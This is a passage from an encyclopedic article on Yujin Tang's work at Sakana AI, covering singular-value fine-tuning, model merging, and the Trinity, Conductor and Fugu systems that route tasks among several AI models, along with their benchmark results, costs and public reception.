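An outside group, Bilgin, Barry and colleagues (2026), reproduced part of the result in *PALoRA*. They trained SVF vectors with the original default settings, as a first step in a method for adding facts to a model without damaging its reasoning. On Mistral 7B, scores rose from 44.2% to 48.3% in school mathematics, from 49.5% to 51.5% in programming, and from 81.7% to 85.1% in science, close to the original results. On Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, the mathematics score rose by five points and the programming score by two, while the science score fell slightly. These results support the training method, but the group did not test the two-pass system.

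The original paper's case against training LoRA by reinforcement learning has held up less well. In the paper's experiment, LoRA trained this way scored 57.9% on school mathematics, well below the unadapted model's 75.9%. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, found that LoRA trained by reinforcement learning raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.5% to 42.5%. They used different models and a different algorithm. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was also one-twentieth of the lowest that Sun and colleagues list for their failed experiment, so the earlier drop may have come from steps that were too large. A review, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), also calls LoRA surprisingly competitive in reinforcement learning.

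SVF adjusts a model's singular values but keeps its directions fixed, so it can't learn anything that requires a new direction. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) argues that ordinary fine-tuning does the reverse, rotating the directions and hardly changing the singular values. In *Diffract* (2026), researchers gave a model further training on mathematics and then restored its original singular values. Its GSM8K accuracy did not change, so the new skill evidently did not depend on changes to those values. SVF can still work, since it adapts a model in a different way.

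In *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off by fine-tuning a model separately on eight tasks and checking how well it could still do school mathematics. SVF preserved that skill more consistently than LoRA but learned the new tasks less well. Their own method rescales every singular value and lets only selected directions change.

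Transformer² credits singular-value fine-tuning to a 2022 paper whose first author, Yanpeng Sun, is a different person from Transformer² co-author Qi Sun. Tang's team called their method novel, although its basic operation already existed. The newer parts of their work are training the vectors by reinforcement learning and choosing or mixing them at run time. Sakana AI later reused the technique in Fugu.

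### Memory, skills, adapters and artificial life

Tang is also last author on *An Evolved Universal Transformer Memory* (Cetin, Sun, Zhao and Tang, 2024). A language model stores information about every word or part of a word as it processes a long text. The team used CMA-ES to train a small network, called a neural attention memory model (NAMM), to select which of these entries to delete. A NAMM trained only on language also worked, without retraining, in models for vision and reinforcement learning.

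CycleQD, by Kuroki, Nakamura, Akiba and Tang (2024), extends evolutionary merging to produce a varied collection of models instead of a single best one. It improves one skill at a time, in rotation, and uses the other skills to keep the collection diverse. Starting from versions of Llama 3 8B, it produced a model that performed about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo across programming, database and operating-system tasks.

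*Text-to-LoRA* (2025), by Charakorn, Cetin, Tang and Lange, removed the need to train a new adapter for every task. Its network generates the LoRA matrices from a written task description in one pass. After training on nine existing adapters, the network could generate replacements that matched the originals on the corresponding tests.

The automated search for artificial life (ASAL), by Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), applies existing AI models to simulated worlds. A model trained on images and text scores pictures of each simulation, for example by how well they match a written description, and an algorithm searches for simulations that score higher. The search found new lifelike patterns in Lenia, a continuous relative of Conway's Game of Life, and in Boids, a simulation of flocking.

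Apart from ASAL, these projects rely mainly on benchmarks, which let researchers change one part of a system and measure the effect on the same questions. Benchmark results cover only what the scoring rule checks. In the Japanese mathematics test, for example, a muddled explanation could earn full marks if it was in Japanese and ended with the right number. Akiba and colleagues acknowledge that their merged models sometimes gave logically incoherent answers, and recommend further checks before anyone uses such models in critical work or releases them to the public.

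## Sakana Fugu and his public statements

Merging models requires access to their weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private for their strongest models. Tang and his colleagues therefore began combining models without needing their weights, by training a small model to assign work to larger ones, first in Trinity and the Conductor and then in Fugu.

### Trinity

Trinity's coordinator is Qwen3-0.6B, an open language model with about 0.6 billion parameters. In *TRINITY*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) discard the text it writes and use only its hidden state, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the conversation so far. They feed these numbers into one added layer, the head, which outputs ten scores, one for each of seven worker models and three roles. The head therefore has 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 weights.

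The scores determine which model takes the next turn and in what role. A thinker plans or criticises, a worker calculates or writes code, and a verifier accepts the answer or returns it for revision. On a question about depreciation, for instance, the coordinator called a thinker to break the problem down, a worker to do the sums, and a verifier to check the result. The process stops when a verifier accepts the answer or after a set number of turns, normally five.

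The team trained the coordinator with sep-CMA-ES, scoring each candidate on 16 complete conversations, each worth 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if not. A generation of about 32 candidates took about 512 conversations, most of them with several calls to large models. Besides the head, the team adjusted only the singular values of one layer in the coordinator, which kept the number of trained parameters below 20,000. Leaving out the singular-value adjustment lowered the average over four benchmarks from 70.4 to 67.9.

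Evolution also did better than the alternatives on a similar budget. It scored 61.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, compared with 59.2% for supervised training, 37.4% for random search and 25.3% for REINFORCE, a basic gradient method for reinforcement learning. REINFORCE scored poorly because each weight has so little effect on a single right-or-wrong score. Supervised training was further behind evolution on mathematics, by nearly ten points.

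The team had limited the length of the models' answers for those comparisons. Without the limit, Trinity scored 86.2% on LiveCodeBench, a record at the time. GPT-5, the best of its worker models, scored 83.8%, which is about four fewer correct answers on the 175-problem test.

According to the paper's statement of contributions, Tang started and led the project, wrote the first version of the algorithm and ran the first experiments. Xu led the later development, and Sun proposed the three roles. The statement is much better evidence of Tang's part in the work than his place at the end of the author list.

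### The Conductor

The Conductor writes its own instructions instead of assigning fixed roles. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer each question with a plan of up to five steps. Each step has a subtask in plain language, the number identifying the worker that should do it, and a list of the earlier answers that worker will see.

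For a problem about counting certain parts of a list, the Conductor prompted model 2, with an empty access list, to devise an efficient algorithm. It then gave model 0 access to model 2's answer and prompted it to write the algorithm in Python. With other access lists, the same format can describe several independent attempts followed by a comparison, or a chain of revisions.

A plan earned 0 if a program couldn't read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to the right answer. The training method, GRPO, generates several plans for the same question and compares their rewards. If four plans earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so their relative scores are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the first plan more likely and the last one less likely. The team needed only 960 problems and 200 rounds of training, because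 the workers could already solve many of them.

The Conductor averaged 77.3 over seven benchmarks, while GPT-5, again the best single worker, averaged 74.8. Some of this lead comes from matching workers to subjects. Using the best worker for each benchmark would give an average of 75.8, which is about 1.0 of the 2.5-point gain. The other 1.5 points require something more, such as choosing the right worker for each question or combining answers.

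### How Fugu handles a request

Fugu is available in a fast version, also called Fugu, and a slower one, Fugu-Ultra. Each looks like a single model to the user. The fast version is a simplified Trinity with no roles, and its head only scores the workers. The head can do this from a hidden state early in the process, before the small model writes anything, and the system then passes the request to the chosen worker.

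Sakana AI trained this version in two stages. In the first, the team ran every worker several times on each of a large number of questions and recorded how often it succeeded. It converted the success rates into target probabilities with the formula

p(j) = exp(r_j / τ) / Σ exp(r_k / τ)

where r_j is worker j's average score and the temperature τ controls how strongly the targets favour the best worker. With three workers that succeed 90%, 60% and 30% of the time and a temperature of 0.3, the targets are 67%, 24% and 9%. The small model learns to reproduce these proportions, so it isn't forced to treat a close second as a failure.

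The second stage used sep-CMA-ES on whole coding tasks built from sessions in tools such as Claude Code and Codex. In these tasks, a worker has to read files, edit them, run programs and react to errors, and the only score is whether the task was finished. According to the team, some models that reason well were unreliable with tools, which the single questions of the first stage could not reveal.

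One task from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, involved merging two versions of a program. The fast version of Fugu first chose GPT-5.5, which set up the files and started the merge. The merge produced a conflict, and the error message was added to the conversation. This changed the hidden state and therefore the scores, so Fugu switched to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus found that neither version of the program contained the rule it needed, and worked out the rule from scratch. "One worker per request" therefore means one worker per turn, and a long task can pass back and forth between several workers.

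Fugu-Ultra is based on the Conductor and plans up to five steps. For a question about the computer game Heroes of Might & Magic III, it produced a plan of this form:

| Step | Worker | Task | Earlier answers it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Attempt the question | None |
| 2 | GPT-5.5 | Attempt the question | None |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Combine the attempts | Both |

The first two answers were each partly right. Gemini got a character's defence value wrong, and GPT-5.5 misapplied one of the game's rules. The second copy of Gemini kept the correct part of each and reached the right answer. For a question in advanced geometry, Ultra used a plan with the same structure but gave GPT-5.5 the final step.

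Tool use required an addition to the Conductor. When workers could see everything the first one had done, they tended to follow the same path and contributed little. In Ultra, a worker therefore sees other workers' actions in the current plan only if its access list includes them. It also sees the tool use from earlier plans in the same conversation, so it doesn't have to find the same files again.

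The team chose these examples from its successful runs. They illustrate the mechanism well but don't show how often a second or third worker helps.

### Launch results

At launch, Sakana AI reported scores on eleven benchmarks, including these:

| Benchmark | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Bench Pro (software repair) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 54.2 | 58.6 |
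| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command line) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 74.6 | 70.3 | 78.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 41.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 92.0 | 94.3 | 93.6 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 53.5 | 58.9 | 56.1 |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 94.8 |

One of the two Fugu versions had the best score on ten of the eleven benchmarks. GPT-5.5 alone had the best score on the other, MRCRv2. Fugu's margins ranged from 4.5 points over Opus on SWE Bench Pro to 0.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which is too small to be meaningful.

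The fast version did badly on SWE Bench Pro. Opus was in its pool, so always choosing Opus should have given a score near 69, but Fugu scored ten points less. Part of the gap may come from the test conditions. The team ran Fugu with a deliberately minimal set of tools but took the other models' scores from their developers wherever possible, and those developers may have used a different set-up. A difference in set-up could also have made Ultra's lead on the same benchmark look larger or smaller than it was.

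The company also described Ultra as level with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, neither of which was in the pool. The scores for those two models came from Anthropic, so the same caution applies.

The team ran all the systems itself in a test of automated AI research. Each system repeatedly changed the training program of a small language model, ran it, and kept the changes that lowered the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text. Each system did three runs of 123 experiments, and each run took about 14 hours on one graphics processor. The single models are identified only by letters.

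| System | Mean final loss | Spread between runs | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu-Ultra | 0.9774 | 0.0019 | 0.9748 |
| Model C | 0.9781 | 0.0011 | 0.9766 |
| Model B | 0.9793 | 0.0025 | 0.9758 |
| Model A | 0.9822 | 0.0017 | 0.9799 |

Ultra came first, but its lead of 0.0007 over model C is less than half the spread between its own runs. With three runs each, chance could easily have produced that order. The team also says Ultra was more consistent, but it was more consistent only than model B, and models A and C varied less. The result suggests that Ultra was at least competitive with the best single model and probably better than the weakest.

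The difference was larger on a test with classical Japanese letters, whose writers scattered the characters over the page. Each system had to write a program that recovers the reading order. Ultra's program scored 0.776 out of 1, compared with 0.642 for the best single model and 0.473 for the fast version. The test used only 25 pages, and the search for better programs apparently used the same pages as the final score, so the programs may do worse on other letters.

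### Later versions

Version 1.1 of Fugu-Ultra followed in July 2026, according to the company's later timeline. Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports gains of up to 7.9 points over the first version at the same price. The upgrade added newer models to the pool, so much of the improvement may come from them rather than from better orchestration. This distinction matters for judging the research, though hardly to customers.

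Sakana AI added two versions of Fugu in September. Fugu Max is designed for low cost and uses a larger pool with many open models, whose weights anyone can download. Fugu Ultra v2 is designed for the highest scores and was best or joint best on five of eight benchmarks. One of the five, SWEFish, is the company's internal benchmark. On Chartography, a test of reading charts, Fugu Ultra v2 scored 48.3, while Fable 5 scored 29.5 and Opus 5 scored 27.3.

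Sakana AI made Fugu Max available to all users of its chat service on 17 September (Sakana AI, *Sakana Chatをアップデート*, 2026). The model was still current on 3 December, when the company began offering startups up to $1,500 in credits for Fugu Max and another of its models (Sakana AI, 2026).

### Cost and dependence on other companies

The first users were less impressed than one might expect from the benchmarks. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) collected their reactions the day after the launch. Ethan Mollick, an AI researcher, called Ultra "incredibly slow" because his usual coding tests took 30 minutes, and he found the results fine but worse than Fable's. Another user used up the five-hour allowance of a $20 plan on one prompt. Developers complained that even the $200 plan lasted less than three hours a week.

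Some reports were favourable, especially on code review. In one comparison, Ultra built a small game in 22 minutes for $7.32, while Opus 4.8 took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, although the tester preferred the game from Opus. These are single trials on tasks the testers chose themselves, so they can't establish a typical cost, but they do show that using several models isn't always slower or more expensive than using one.

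The Decoder noted that the launch announcement did not cover how much orchestration adds to token use, and so to the bill. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The company has since responded mainly with a cheaper product. Sakana AI charges $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Fugu Max, and says the model's output price is 40–60% below those of three named competitors. Ultra v2 costs $5 and $30, according to OpenRouter's *Fugu Ultra v2*. Lower prices do not make Ultra faster, and they only partly resolve the objection about cost, because the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the system uses.

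Critics' other objection was that Fugu still depends on the models in its pool. At the launch, Sakana AI presented Fugu as protection against relying on one supplier, citing recent export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. If a provider withdraws a model, Fugu can send the work to other models. But the pool at launch included leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and if several of these companies restricted access at once, Fugu would have far fewer leading models to use.

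Both sides are right about different risks. A pool of models protects against losing one supplier if the others can do the same work, but it can't protect against losing all of them. Sakana AI later stressed that Ultra v2 achieved its scores without Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, but this doesn't show that it could do without all closed models. The open models in Fugu Max offer better protection because a developer can't take back weights that others have already downloaded.

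### What Tang has said in public

Tang has published most of his views on where AI is heading jointly with colleagues. The conclusion to *TRINITY*, a paper by Xu, Tang and others, calls systems of collaborating models a promising alternative to making single models ever larger. In the Fugu team's report, Sakana AI goes further and suggests that if companies can improve AI by combining existing models, the benefits of the most advanced AI could spread across more organisations and regions instead of going mainly to those able to train the largest models.

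The team calls this idea speculative. It depends on other companies continuing to train powerful models and to sell or release them. Sakana AI did not offer Fugu in the European Union at launch because of data protection and other EU rules, and in December the startup credits still excluded companies operating in the EU, the United Kingdom or Switzerland.

No public statement by Tang himself on alignment, AI risk or regulation has come to light. The closest is a short ethics statement in *TRINITY*, in which he and his five co-authors identified no ethical concerns, reasoning that the work only improved performance on existing benchmarks and involved no human subjects, sensitive data or potential for misuse. The statement can't be taken as his view of Fugu, because Fugu's workers edit files and run programs, whereas Trinity could plan tool use but not carry it out.
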